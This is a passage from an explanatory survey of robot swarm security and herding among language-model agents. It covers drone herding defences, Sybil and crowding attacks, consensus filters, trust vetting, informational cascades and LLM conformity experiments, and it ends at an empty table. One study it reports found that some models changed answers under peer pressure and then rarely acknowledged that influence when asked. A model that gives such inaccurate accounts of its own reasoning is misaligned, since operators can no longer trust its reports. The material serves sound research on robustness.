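Chipade and Panagou answered this objection in *Aerial Swarm Defense using Interception and Herding Strategies* (2023) by treating risk-averse attackers, which avoid collisions, differently from risk-taking attackers, which put their mission ahead of their survival. They suggest that risk-averse attackers may want to loiter and collect information, while risk-taking ones may want to cause damage. This partly defends the original assumption, since recklessness has a downside for a drone that has to keep filming, though not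 for one built to crash into its target.

The defenders can't tell whether attackers are cautious or reckless, so they guess from the formation. They presume that groups of three or more are cautious and herd them. They presume that single attackers and pairs are reckless and intercept them, with one defender for each attacker. An intercepting defender comes within 5 metres and physically damages the attacker, which brings back the danger to people below that herding was meant to avoid.

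Either guess can be wrong. Cautious drones flying separately would be intercepted unnecessarily. Reckless drones in a tight group are a bigger problem, because the defenders reclassify a group only when its centre is closer to the protected area than the place where the defenders gathered and it is still flying inwards. The defenders must then catch it from behind. They had a fair chance of doing so in the simulations, where they could fly at about 12 metres per second against the attackers' 6, but an attacker could use faster drones.

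The paper describes in detail a simulation with 16 defenders and 16 attackers. The attackers began as a group of ten, a group of four and two individuals. After 93 seconds, the group of ten split into two groups of four and two individuals. These two individuals tried to get round the ends of the line, and the defenders at the ends let go of the string and intercepted them. The other defenders enclosed both new groups by 130 seconds. The original group of four was inside a ring by 146 seconds, and all three rings reached safe areas.

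### What the mixed strategy costs

Guaranteeing enough defenders still requires one for each attacker. Chipade and Panagou also tried 14 defenders against 16 attackers, where the program had to assign five defenders to a group of six. If that group had scattered completely, one attacker would have had no defender assigned to it. An opponent with cheaper drones could send enough of them to outnumber the defenders.

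The other drawback is computing time. When a swarm splits, a program must assign defenders to the resulting groups and lone attackers. With 30 defenders, two groups and eight lone attackers, it has 30 × 10 = 300 yes-or-no decisions to make, and in the worst case the work doubles with each extra decision. The exact program took about 25 seconds for 30 attackers, eight of them flying alone, and attackers moving at 6 metres per second cover 150 metres in that time.

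Chipade and Panagou therefore offer two shortcuts. The first lets only the defenders near the ends of the string intercept attackers. The second also divides the attackers into left and right halves, repeatedly if necessary, and solves each part separately. It can produce a new plan two to five times a second for up to 60 attackers, with up to 24 of them acting individually. In their tests, its plans were at most 4% worse than the first's.

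Both shortcuts assume that attackers leaving a group break away sideways from its outer edges. This is reasonable for attackers trying to get round a barrier, but a designer could instead make drones leave from the middle of the group. That might draw defenders all the way from the ends of the string.

### Other approaches

A defender can also protect an area without enclosing the attackers. *Adversarial Patrolling Using a Shepherding Approach* (Zhou, El-Fiqi and Hussein, 2024) simulates a defender that predicts the effects of different combinations of shepherding behaviours and picks the one that best keeps attackers away from the areas it guards. Unlike earlier patrolling methods, this one doesn't divide the terrain into a grid or network. It also needs no strings, but it relies on attackers reacting to the defender, so attackers without that caution would defeat it even more easily than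 they would defeat StringNet.

More recent work focuses on practical limits. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) proposes an approximate check of whether StringNet's defenders can gather in time, because the exact calculation becomes too slow for large swarms. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) considers defenders with uncertain information about the attackers, whereas StringNet's defenders receive every position and velocity.

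Kriuk and Kriuk (2025), in *Shepherd Grid Strategy*, also have defenders surround a drone, but to strike it together rather than herd it to a safe area. In simulation, the defenders intercepted the drone more than 95% of the time, compared with 65% for traditional methods. This approach doesn't depend on the target trying to avoid destruction, but the wreckage falls on whatever is underneath.

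## Malicious members of a swarm and rules that limit them

StringNet works because cautious drones turn away from anything they might hit. The same caution lets a hostile member push its own swarm around by deliberately crowding robots that always make way for their neighbours.

*Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) describes this attack on a flock that surrounds and follows a moving target. Each robot's velocity is the sum of a pull towards the target, a term that matches its neighbours' velocities, and a push away from each neighbour. In the paper's simulation, the pull in metres per second is 3 times the distance to the target in metres, and each push is 1 divided by the distance to the neighbour. A robot half a metre from the target is therefore pulled towards it at 1.5 metres per second. A neighbour a metre away pushes it at only 1 metre per second, but one 20 centimetres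 away pushes it at 5, so a hostile robot can drive others away from the target by getting between them and it.

A hostile robot can also mount a Sybil attack, in which it broadcasts under several identities so that the others avoid robots that don't exist. In a simulation with 13 robots and a target moving at 2 metres per second, attackers took over three robots, and each of these simulated one extra robot. Together, the three real robots and three fake ones could push the flock far enough back for the target to escape.

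The paper's formula implies that a perfectly placed attack at these speeds could break the tracking in about 0.13 seconds, although the simulated attackers pushed slowly. "Escape" here means only that the robots lose track of the target. They can fly at more than twice its speed and could catch up later, but the model gives them the target's position only while they are tracking it.

### Opening a gap in a circle

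In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated agents that guard a target by circling it. Each guard tries to stay at a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour at a slight angle, which spreads the guards out and keeps them circling. They exchange no messages, so they can't check whether a neighbour is genuine.

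The intruders keep the same distance from the target as the guards, but they move away only from each other, and slowly. The attack is most effective when they enter the circle together after it has settled. As they drift apart, they push the guards ahead of them and leave a gap behind.

Wolf and colleagues ran 9,072 simulations and measured the largest gap as a share of the circle. With two intruders among 8 guards, the gap averaged 23.5%. Among 64 guards, it was 6.5% with two intruders and 7.8% with eight. They conclude that denser swarms resist the attack better, and the gap was smaller in the denser swarm. However, evenly spaced guards are 12.5% of the circle apart in a swarm of 8 and only 1.6% apart in a swarm of 64, so the gap made by two intruders was about 1.9 times the normal spacing in the smaller swarm and about 4 times in the larger one. The simulations did not track collisions,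 which would probably be more common in a crowded circle.

Changing the guards' own rules worked better. When guards could move twice as far to avoid a neighbour as to correct their distance from the target, the intruders never opened a gap.

### Holding a malicious member in place

Expelling a malicious robot may leave a task unfinished, and the expelled robot can still crash into the group. *Flocking control against the malicious agent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes keeping the robot in the flock. The malicious agent in the paper uses the normal flocking rule but falsifies how strongly it responds to attraction, repulsion and its neighbours' velocities. It flees when its repulsion is strong and it has no attraction, and it tries to ram the others when its attraction is strong and it has no repulsion.

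A malicious agent's neighbours contain it by forming a regular polygon around it. Suppose four neighbours fly 10 metres to its north, east, south and west, and the agent has multiplied its repulsion by fifty. The northern neighbour now pushes it south fifty times as hard as usual, but the southern one pushes it north just as hard. The forces cancel no matter what strengths the agent has chosen, so once its velocity matches its neighbours', it flies along with them. These neighbours ignore the rest of the flock, which follows them.

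The method requires the agent to have at least two neighbours, all initially in range of each other. It also relies on the agent still reacting to every neighbour by the same formula, so the polygon would not hold an agent that ignored its neighbours and flew off.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Jardine and Givigi (2026) object to methods that estimate a malicious agent's settings and rearrange the flock around it, because these methods let one agent drive everybody's path. They study a milder problem, in which robots with partly conflicting goals have limited trust in each other. Even honest disagreement can break up a flock. In one of their simulations, seven agents with different fixed preferences for how much distance to keep between them drifted apart.

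In one proposed solution, each agent works out a neighbour's preferred distance by watching it and adjusts its own preference to match, but only within limits. An agent with limits of 5 and 15 units would adapt to a neighbour that stays 12 units away, but would stop adapting if the neighbour came within 3 units.

### Ignoring the extremes

The main defence, resilient consensus, limits how far false information can sway the other robots. Robots often have to agree on a number, such as a speed or an altitude. Usually, each robot repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours'. A single robot that never changes its value can then bring all the others to that value, as one agent with a fixed heading can turn a whole flock.

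LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, add a filter to the averaging. The designer picks a number F, the most malicious neighbours an agent should be able to withstand. At each step, every agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. It discards the F largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
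3. It averages what is left with its own value.

Suppose an agent at 5 receives the values 1, 4, 6 and 100 from its neighbours. Without the filter, it averages all five numbers and moves to 23.2. With F = 1, it discards 1 and 100, averages 4, 5 and 6, and stays at 5. The agent doesn't need to know which neighbour is lying, but it may well have discarded an honest neighbour's 1 along with the false 100.

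A less extreme lie can get through, but its effect is limited. If a false value above the agent's own survives, the agent has discarded F others at least as large. There are at most F liars, and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the discarded values was honest. The surviving lie therefore falls between the agent's own value and that honest one. No honest agent can leave the range in which the honest agents started, whatever the shape of the network.

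### How well connected the network must be

The filter can also prevent honest agents from agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four honest agents. Each agent is linked to everyone else in its own group and to two agents in the other group. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, then with F = 2 each agent discards both values from the other group as extreme, and no agent ever changes its value.

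This network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five of its eight members to cut it in two. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the example, no member of either group has more than two neighbours outside it, so the network is not 3-robust. A member with three would have kept one outside value and started to move its group.

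The theorem linking robustness to F depends on how the malicious agents are distributed:

- If no honest agent has more than F malicious neighbours, the honest agents are certain to agree when the network is (2F + 1)-robust. It must be at least (F + 1)-robust, but that is not always enough.
- If the whole network contains at most F malicious agents, the exact condition is called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined have that many neighbours outside their own group.

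A fully connected network of 100 agents meets the second condition with up to 49 malicious members. These results assume that a malicious agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, as it must if they only watch it move. LeBlanc and colleagues give separate conditions for Byzantine agents, which can send each neighbour a different value.

They also simulated 14 agents whose best-connected member was malicious. Under plain averaging, it prevented agreement and pulled the others' values outside their starting range. With the filter and F = 1, the others agreed on a value within that range. Removing about half of the links in nine out of every ten steps slowed agreement but did not prevent it, which is encouraging for moving robots, whose links often break and re-form.

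However, *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* notes that robustness, this 2022 paper's central property, is coNP-complete to verify, so no known method of checking a network is sure to stay fast as the network grows. Designers therefore look for layouts that guarantee robustness without a check.

Headings and positions raise another problem because they have more than one component. Suppose each honest agent gives two statements the same score, with the pairs ranging from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A filter applied to each score separately would allow (0.2, 0.8), since both numbers are between 0 and 1, but no average of the honest agents' pairs gives that result. In *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (Chen, Wen and Li, 2025), each agent uses its neighbours' states to construct a "safe kernel" and moves towards a point inside it. If an attacker blocks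 a neighbour's messages, the agent uses the last one it received from that neighbour.

*Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) studies robots that must all meet at one place. Earlier work guaranteed success with one Byzantine robot, and this paper extends the guarantee to a number of Byzantine robots that grows with the size of the swarm. It is still unknown whether the robots can withstand a constant fraction of Byzantine members.

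### Asking the neighbours whom to trust

The filter judges a value by comparing it with others, so an attacker can defeat it by inventing enough robots. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues instead try to identify the senders. Messages from invented robots come from the same transmitter, and the pattern of the radio signal can reveal this, though not reliably. Their method works in three stages:

1. Every robot broadcasts several messages. Each listener judges from the signals whether a sender is genuine, and trusts it provisionally if the evidence is at least evenly balanced.
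2. The robots tell their neighbours whom they trust.
3. To decide about a particular sender, a robot takes a majority vote among the neighbours it provisionally trusts that can also hear that sender.

If each signal is right five times out of six, a robot that follows the majority of three signals will be right about 93% of the time. If five honest robots each do this independently and then vote, the result will be right about 99.6% of the time.

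The researchers calculated how many rounds of messages a fully connected team would need for at least an even chance of getting the verdicts right. The team had ten detectable false robots for every honest one, and one hidden adversary for every two honest ones. A hidden adversary creates no false robots, so its signal looks genuine, but it can lie about which robots it trusts.

| Honest robots | Rounds using neighbours' opinions | Rounds using only a robot's own observations |
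|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 7 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 43 |

A larger team needs fewer rounds because each robot has more opinions to draw on. Unlike the filter alone, the method can also cope with false robots that greatly outnumber the honest ones. In a test with 12 robots and two invented ones, only the links to the invented robots made the network appear robust enough to withstand one liar. The filter rejected one false value, and the group then drifted towards the other. When the robots vetted each other before using the filter, they agreed on the right position for their target.

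Vetting also rescued the flock of 13 in the tracking simulation. Once the robots ignored the invented members, they could fly around the three hijacked ones, which took up too little space to block them.

The main weakness of vetting is that it detects false identities but not false statements. A single hostile robot that creates no false identities passes the test, as a shill would. Honest robots must also outnumber hidden adversaries among the neighbours any two robots share, and the proofs assume the robots' observations are independent. A wall that distorted the signal for a whole group of robots could make them all wrong at the same time.

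*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) makes each robot give some weight to its own starting value as well as to its neighbours' messages. The paper proves that the legitimate robots still reach agreement and gives an upper limit on how far malicious robots can shift the result.

Robots might also learn which reports to trust. In *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022) trained simulated robots to decide together whether a floor was mostly black or mostly white while malicious members broadcast the wrong answer. The robots learned to adjust the weight they gave to each answer, but they did not perform significantly better than robots with constant weights.

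Wise and colleagues suggest that the constant rule may already protect the robots, because each new message makes up only 10% of a robot's updated opinion. A single lie therefore does little harm, but after 22 false messages in a row, only about a tenth of the robot's original opinion would remain.

### Connections that help the filter also help a stampede

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that adding links never makes a network less robust, and that a fully connected network is the most robust. This favours connecting every agent to every other to resist liars, but Feldman and colleagues attribute stampedes in their model to a horizon so wide that the population is "essentially a fully connected graph".

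To withstand F malicious agents anywhere in the network, every agent must have at least 2F neighbours. In Feldman's flocking phase, an agent with a horizon of 1.6 starts with about 7 others in range, which allows for at most 3 malicious agents. At a horizon of 3.2, where stampedes appear, it has about 24, which allows for at most 12. At a horizon of 0.1, most agents have no neighbours, so they have nothing to filter.

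A stampede is consistent with resilient consensus, which requires only that the honest agents agree on a value within their starting range. If the agents start with headings in every direction, any shared heading is within that range, including one that leads over a cliff. The filter prevents a few malicious agents from taking the group somewhere no honest agent was going, but it can't prevent the honest agents from all going the wrong way.

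A designer could perhaps have robots consult a wide network about whom to trust but align only with a few nearby robots, so that local groups would still move in different directions. Crowd Vetting's opinions about trust would suit this arrangement, though its simulations did not test it. Giving each robot a goal or sensor reading that its neighbours can't override would also help, since the agents in the Feldman model have neither.

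### Lies that stay close to the average

An attacker who knows how a filter works can send false reports that it will accept. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots estimating what share of a floor was white, where the correct answer was 25%. An existing defence accepted only reports within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average, so the malicious robots reported 9 points below it. When the average was 25%, they reported about 16%, and they lowered their reports as the average fell, which moved the swarm's estimate towards zero.

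The same defence failed in another way when half of the original swarm was malicious and always reported 0%. The average fell so low that the filter rejected honest newcomers and preserved the false average.

Zakir and colleagues had the robots vote on expelling members instead. Each robot lists suspects using its own private test, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots must submit a number of acceptable estimates before they can vote, and requiring ten worked better than requiring one. But robots that lied subtly were still hard to catch. In the experiment that began with malicious robots already in the swarm, about a third of the members remained malicious, and the voters expelled more honest robots by mistake than when the lies were crude.

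Feldman's herder gets past a filter even more easily when it amplifies the agent closest to the average heading, because that agent is not an outlier. Suppose an agent heading at 0° has four ordinary neighbours at −60°, −20°, 30° and 70°, and also hears the amplified agent at 10°. These angles are close enough together to average as ordinary numbers. With F = 1 and no amplification, the agent discards −60° and 70° and turns to 5°, the average of the rest. If nine bots repeat the amplified agent's heading, the agent at 0° hears 10° ten times, discards the same two neighbours and turns to 8.5°.

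Raising F to nine, the actual number of bots, strengthens the filter but hardly helps. The agent then discards the headings of all four ordinary neighbours and seven of the ten copies of the heading the herder chose. It averages its own heading with the three remaining copies and turns to 7.5°.

The conclusion that the filter would fail here is inferred from its rule, not from running it in the Feldman model. LeBlanc and colleagues confirm the general weakness, noting that the malicious agent in their simulation could have brought the group to any value in the starting range by choosing that value at the outset and never changing it. Their definition of resilience permits this because an honest agent might have proposed the same value. The filter should work better against a herder that amplifies an agent far from the average, as long as no agent hears more than F copies.

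Vetting is more promising against amplification because it checks how many sources are sending signals, regardless of their content. If a robot could tell that nine of the ten signals came from one transmitter, it would ignore those nine and turn to 5° as before. Social media accounts have no radio signal to compare, so a platform would have to find other evidence that one operator runs them.

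## Runaway cascades among language-model agents

If one transmitter sends nine of the ten signals a robot receives, vetting can reveal that those nine amount to a single opinion. Agreement among ten genuine agents can be nearly as uninformative, because the last eight may have copied the first two. Economists showed in 1992 how such copying can arise even among people who reason perfectly. More recently, researchers have looked for it among language-model agents.

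### How sensible people come to ignore what they know

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Suppose 99 hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A arrives first.

The first person goes into A. The second has a hint for B but can infer that the first had a hint for A. The two hints cancel out, which leaves only the 51%, so the second person goes into A too. The third learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either hint. The third and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the second. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

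Torney's agents treated their neighbours' guesses as independent even when some were copies. Banerjee's diners know exactly who is copying and make no mistakes, but a diner who copies gives no information to the people behind. If the second person had been a nomad who always followed their own hint, the third would have known of one hint for each restaurant. The third person's own hint favoured B, so they would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee points out that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

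An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy the person before, whatever their own information. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often a group goes wrong when its members decide in turn. In the simplest version, each person chooses whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and tosses a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced.

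Suppose p is 0.6, the first two people have adopted, and the third has an unfavourable signal. The third person can weigh the evidence like this:

- The first adoption reveals a favourable signal, which multiplies the odds that the thing is good by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.
- The second adoption reveals less, because that person may have had an unfavourable signal and tossed a coin. Someone following an adopter adopts 80% of the time if the thing is good and 70% if it is bad, so the odds rise by 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14.
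- The third person's own signal multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.

The product is 1.14, which still favours adopting. The third person adopts despite the unfavourable signal, and everyone later does the same.

If each person's private signal is right with probability p, the chance that no cascade has started after an even number of people, n, is (p − p²)^(n/2). With p at 0.6, that is 24% after two people and less than 0.1% after ten. The cascade is right about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for one person relying on a private signal. A majority vote among 101 such people would be right about 98% of the time, so people who watch each other lose nearly all the information the group has.

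These cascades are also fragile. Everyone in the group knows that its behaviour rests on very few signals, so a little new public evidence can reverse it. Agents in the stampede phase of the Feldman model have no outside evidence that could reverse their behaviour. Real choices are rarely so clear-cut, so from here on "cascade" is used more loosely for a sequence of choices in which each agent sees the earlier ones and amplifies early accidents, even if it gives its own judgment some weight.

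### Running history eight times

Nobody can tell from one hit song how much of its success was luck, because its history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts repeated that kind of history in an experiment (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to visit an online market with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs.

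Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. Eight of these worlds started with zero downloads and developed separately. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Showing people download counts made successful songs more successful and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. The songs that people liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly when people could see the counts, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but almost any level of success was possible for the rest.

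This experiment is known as Music Lab. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reported a version of Music Lab for language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that the songs could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and said whether it would recommend each one. Each recommendation raised that song's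 count by one before the next agent's turn.

The researchers created 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

| Worlds per model | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 independent | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| 8 with weak influence | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| 8 with strong influence | 720 | Titles with counts, the most recommended first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Every population ran on a single model.

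The independent world, where agents see no counts, separates copying from shared causes, which comparing people's posts by timing and vocabulary cannot do. Even there, the agents concentrated on a few songs far more than people did. On the Gini scale, where 0 means all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean one song takes nearly everything, the models averaged 0.446 and the people in Music Lab 0.187. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the songs were different, but agents running on the same model probably have similar tastes despite their personas. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compare each influenced world with the same model's independent world.

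### Measuring following and stampedes

Both of the main measures use a song's market share, which is its share of all the recommendations in its world. Divergence measures how far a world has moved from independent judgment:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a song's share in the influenced world and q is its share in the independent world. The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero. If three songs have independent shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and influence changes these to 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is 0.20. If the agents instead give 80% to the least popular song and 10% to each of the others, it is 0.84. Divergence is therefore larger when agents converge on a song that few of them would have chosen alone.

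Unpredictability measures how much a song's share of recommendations differs between worlds with the same model and songs. If a song gets 10% of the recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference is 8 percentage points. Hashemi and colleagues average this difference over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, then over all 48 songs.

They use the two measures to distinguish following, which they call herding, from a stampede. If seeing the counts made agents in every world exaggerate the same favourite, high divergence would show that the agents were following, but unpredictability would be low because the worlds would agree. A stampede also requires feedback that amplifies small early differences, so that separate worlds come to favour different songs. High unpredictability is therefore good evidence of a self-reinforcing process, though the test would miss a stampede that went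 the same way in every world.

### Thirty agents decide for the rest

Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent judgment under both levels of influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The gap narrowed because ordering the list by popularity affected people more. It raised the models' divergence by about 65%, which implies that human divergence rose nearly fourfold.

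Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the crowd less than non-reasoning models, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, a typical recommendation in the non-reasoning models' worlds went to a song with about five times its independent share, compared with about 1.7 times for reasoning models. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5 or people.

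The worlds also diverged from one another. Average unpredictability for non-reasoning models under strong influence was 0.0292, which is large relative to the average song's share of 0.021. At that level, two worlds with the same model and the same songs had only about 30% of their recommendations in common, compared with about 93% for two random halves of an independent world. Reasoning models were roughly half as unpredictable as the others, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people.

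Hashemi and colleagues compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents to see how much the early agents mattered. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Population | Popularity and independent appeal: weak influence | Strong influence | First 30 and later choices: weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
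| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices in effect determined those of the other 690. A high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't prove influence by itself, since early and late agents with the same taste will also agree. Shared taste probably explains much of GPT-5's correlation, because its popular songs were also the ones it favoured independently. The best evidence of a cascade is a large gap between the two correlations, as in the non-reasoning models.

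More capable models were generally less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. But the reasoning models also scored much higher on the index, averaging 32 against 11 for the other models, and 13 models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability.

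### Do cascades correct themselves?

Over time, people's choices moved back towards the better songs. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched it more closely in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. This could not happen in a strict informational cascade, where choices stop depending on private information, so people evidently kept listening to the music as well as looking at the counts.

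The models' worlds showed no such pattern. Some moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This lack of correction matters more for Gemma 3 4B, which started far from its independent judgment, than for GPT-5, which stayed fairly close to its own throughout. Each world ended after 720 agents, and Hashemi and colleagues allow that longer runs might bring some correction.

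Changing the settings did not remove the effect. Lowering the non-reasoning models' "temperature" from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes their answers less random, slightly increased their average divergence, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average for all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Agents that can read only four songs have to choose them by title and count, and a song that nobody opens cannot recover.

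### How good is the comparison with people?

The human figures are only a rough benchmark. People listened to recorded songs by real bands and downloaded the ones they wanted, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also try as many songs as they liked. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid, while agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues say their version would need to be repeated with people before anyone could attribute the differences to the language models themselves.

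Agents in the independent worlds had clear favourites, which suggests that agents elsewhere didn't follow the counts just because generated lyrics are so alike. The gap between models and people may be larger than it looks, because people tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list. A list in order of popularity therefore concentrates their choices even if they don't care what others like. Most of the models chose about equally from all positions when the order was random. Some of the human response to strong influence was therefore probably a response to position, which would also help explain why human divergence rose so much.

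It is also unclear to what extent the agents were mistaken. They had to say whether they would recommend a song to others, and a song's popularity is reasonable evidence of what others like. As in Banerjee's restaurant example, each agent could have acted sensibly even as the group's choices stopped reflecting its members' own preferences. The agents were not rewarded for being right, and taste has no correct answer, so the results may not apply to tasks such as checking a calculation.

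The experiment also didn't test groups that mix several models or let agents argue with each other, as real systems may do. Its models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. More capable models followed other agents less on this task, which suggests that newer models would follow even less. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, and agents that pressure each other, could increase following.

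### What makes one agent give way

A cascade starts when individual agents change their answers. Most experiments on this adapt a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer. To test a language model, the experimenter just writes in the prompt that other agents have chosen a particular answer.

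A model changes its answer most readily when a peer gives one it already finds plausible. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) measured how likely GPT-4o mini was to give each answer to a multiple-choice question, then told it that a peer had chosen one of them. It changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, but 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer the model found least likely. It changed most when its confidence in its own answer was low and its "perceived confidence" in the peer was high. Except in some tests with peers of different education or status, "perceived confidence" means the probability the model gave to the peer's answer, not how sure the peer sounded.

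Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times. For example, one model usually completed the "______ destruction of the rainforest" with "relentless". It then chose between that word and an alternative 100 times alone. It chose between them another 100 times after reading that the other participants had all chosen the word it picked less often.

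With ten other participants, models chose the others' word 49 percentage points more often if it was one they sometimes wrote themselves. For words they had never written, the increase was 30 points if the meaning was close to their favourite, 24 if moderately close, and zero if far away. The difference between 30 and 24 could be chance, but the drop to zero is very clear. These results are some of the most direct support for the Feldman model's assumption that agents influence each other less as their positions move apart. However, they come from only ten sentences, and another language model judged which words were close.

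Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that a group's influence on a model grew with its size up to about five other participants, then levelled off. They suggest, but did not test, that a few agents proposing a series of small, plausible changes might move a model further than a large crowd proposing one big change. That would interest anyone trying to steer a population deliberately.

A group's track record also affects how often a model adopts its wrong answers. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm from 3,299 reasoning questions, on which six other agents answer before the model. They measured how often a model in the group got a question wrong that it got right alone. Across the largest models from five families, the average was 23.5% when the others gave a wrong answer, and 31.3% when they did so after several rounds of correct answers.

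The highest figure, 47.2%, came when the other agents had been wrong for several rounds and then gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but it looks more like the opposite. The model abandoned a correct answer because agents it had reason to distrust gave the same answer. Feldman's agents could never do this.

Operators also can't reliably find out whether agents are copying others just by asking them. When Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain answers that had changed under influence, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

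### Resisting bad influence and accepting good correction

An agent that never changes its answer can't be misled by its peers, but it also ignores peers who could correct it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures resistance and receptivity in 23 open models. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it switches from a wrong answer when its peers unanimously give the right one.

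The questions came from three sets: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test; GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models adopted it in place of a correct one 22.8% of the time on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA. Models kept their correct answers more often where they could check an answer themselves.

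Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer, while peers who added a short reason were slightly more persuasive. When one peer gave the correct answer, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer on MMLU only 15.3% of the time. A peer who gave a different wrong answer hardly helped. A dissenter among language models seems to need to be right, unlike Feldman's nomads, who held the group back merely by being different.

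Resistance increased with a model's accuracy but not with its size. This appears to contradict Weng and colleagues, who found that larger models were more independent. Qwen2's independence, for example, rose from 19.6% at 7 billion parameters to 57.6% at 72 billion. The findings probably differ because larger models within a family are usually also more accurate, while size is a much poorer guide to accuracy across 19 families.

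Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways to make models more resistant. The table shows the effects of five of them on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Method | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
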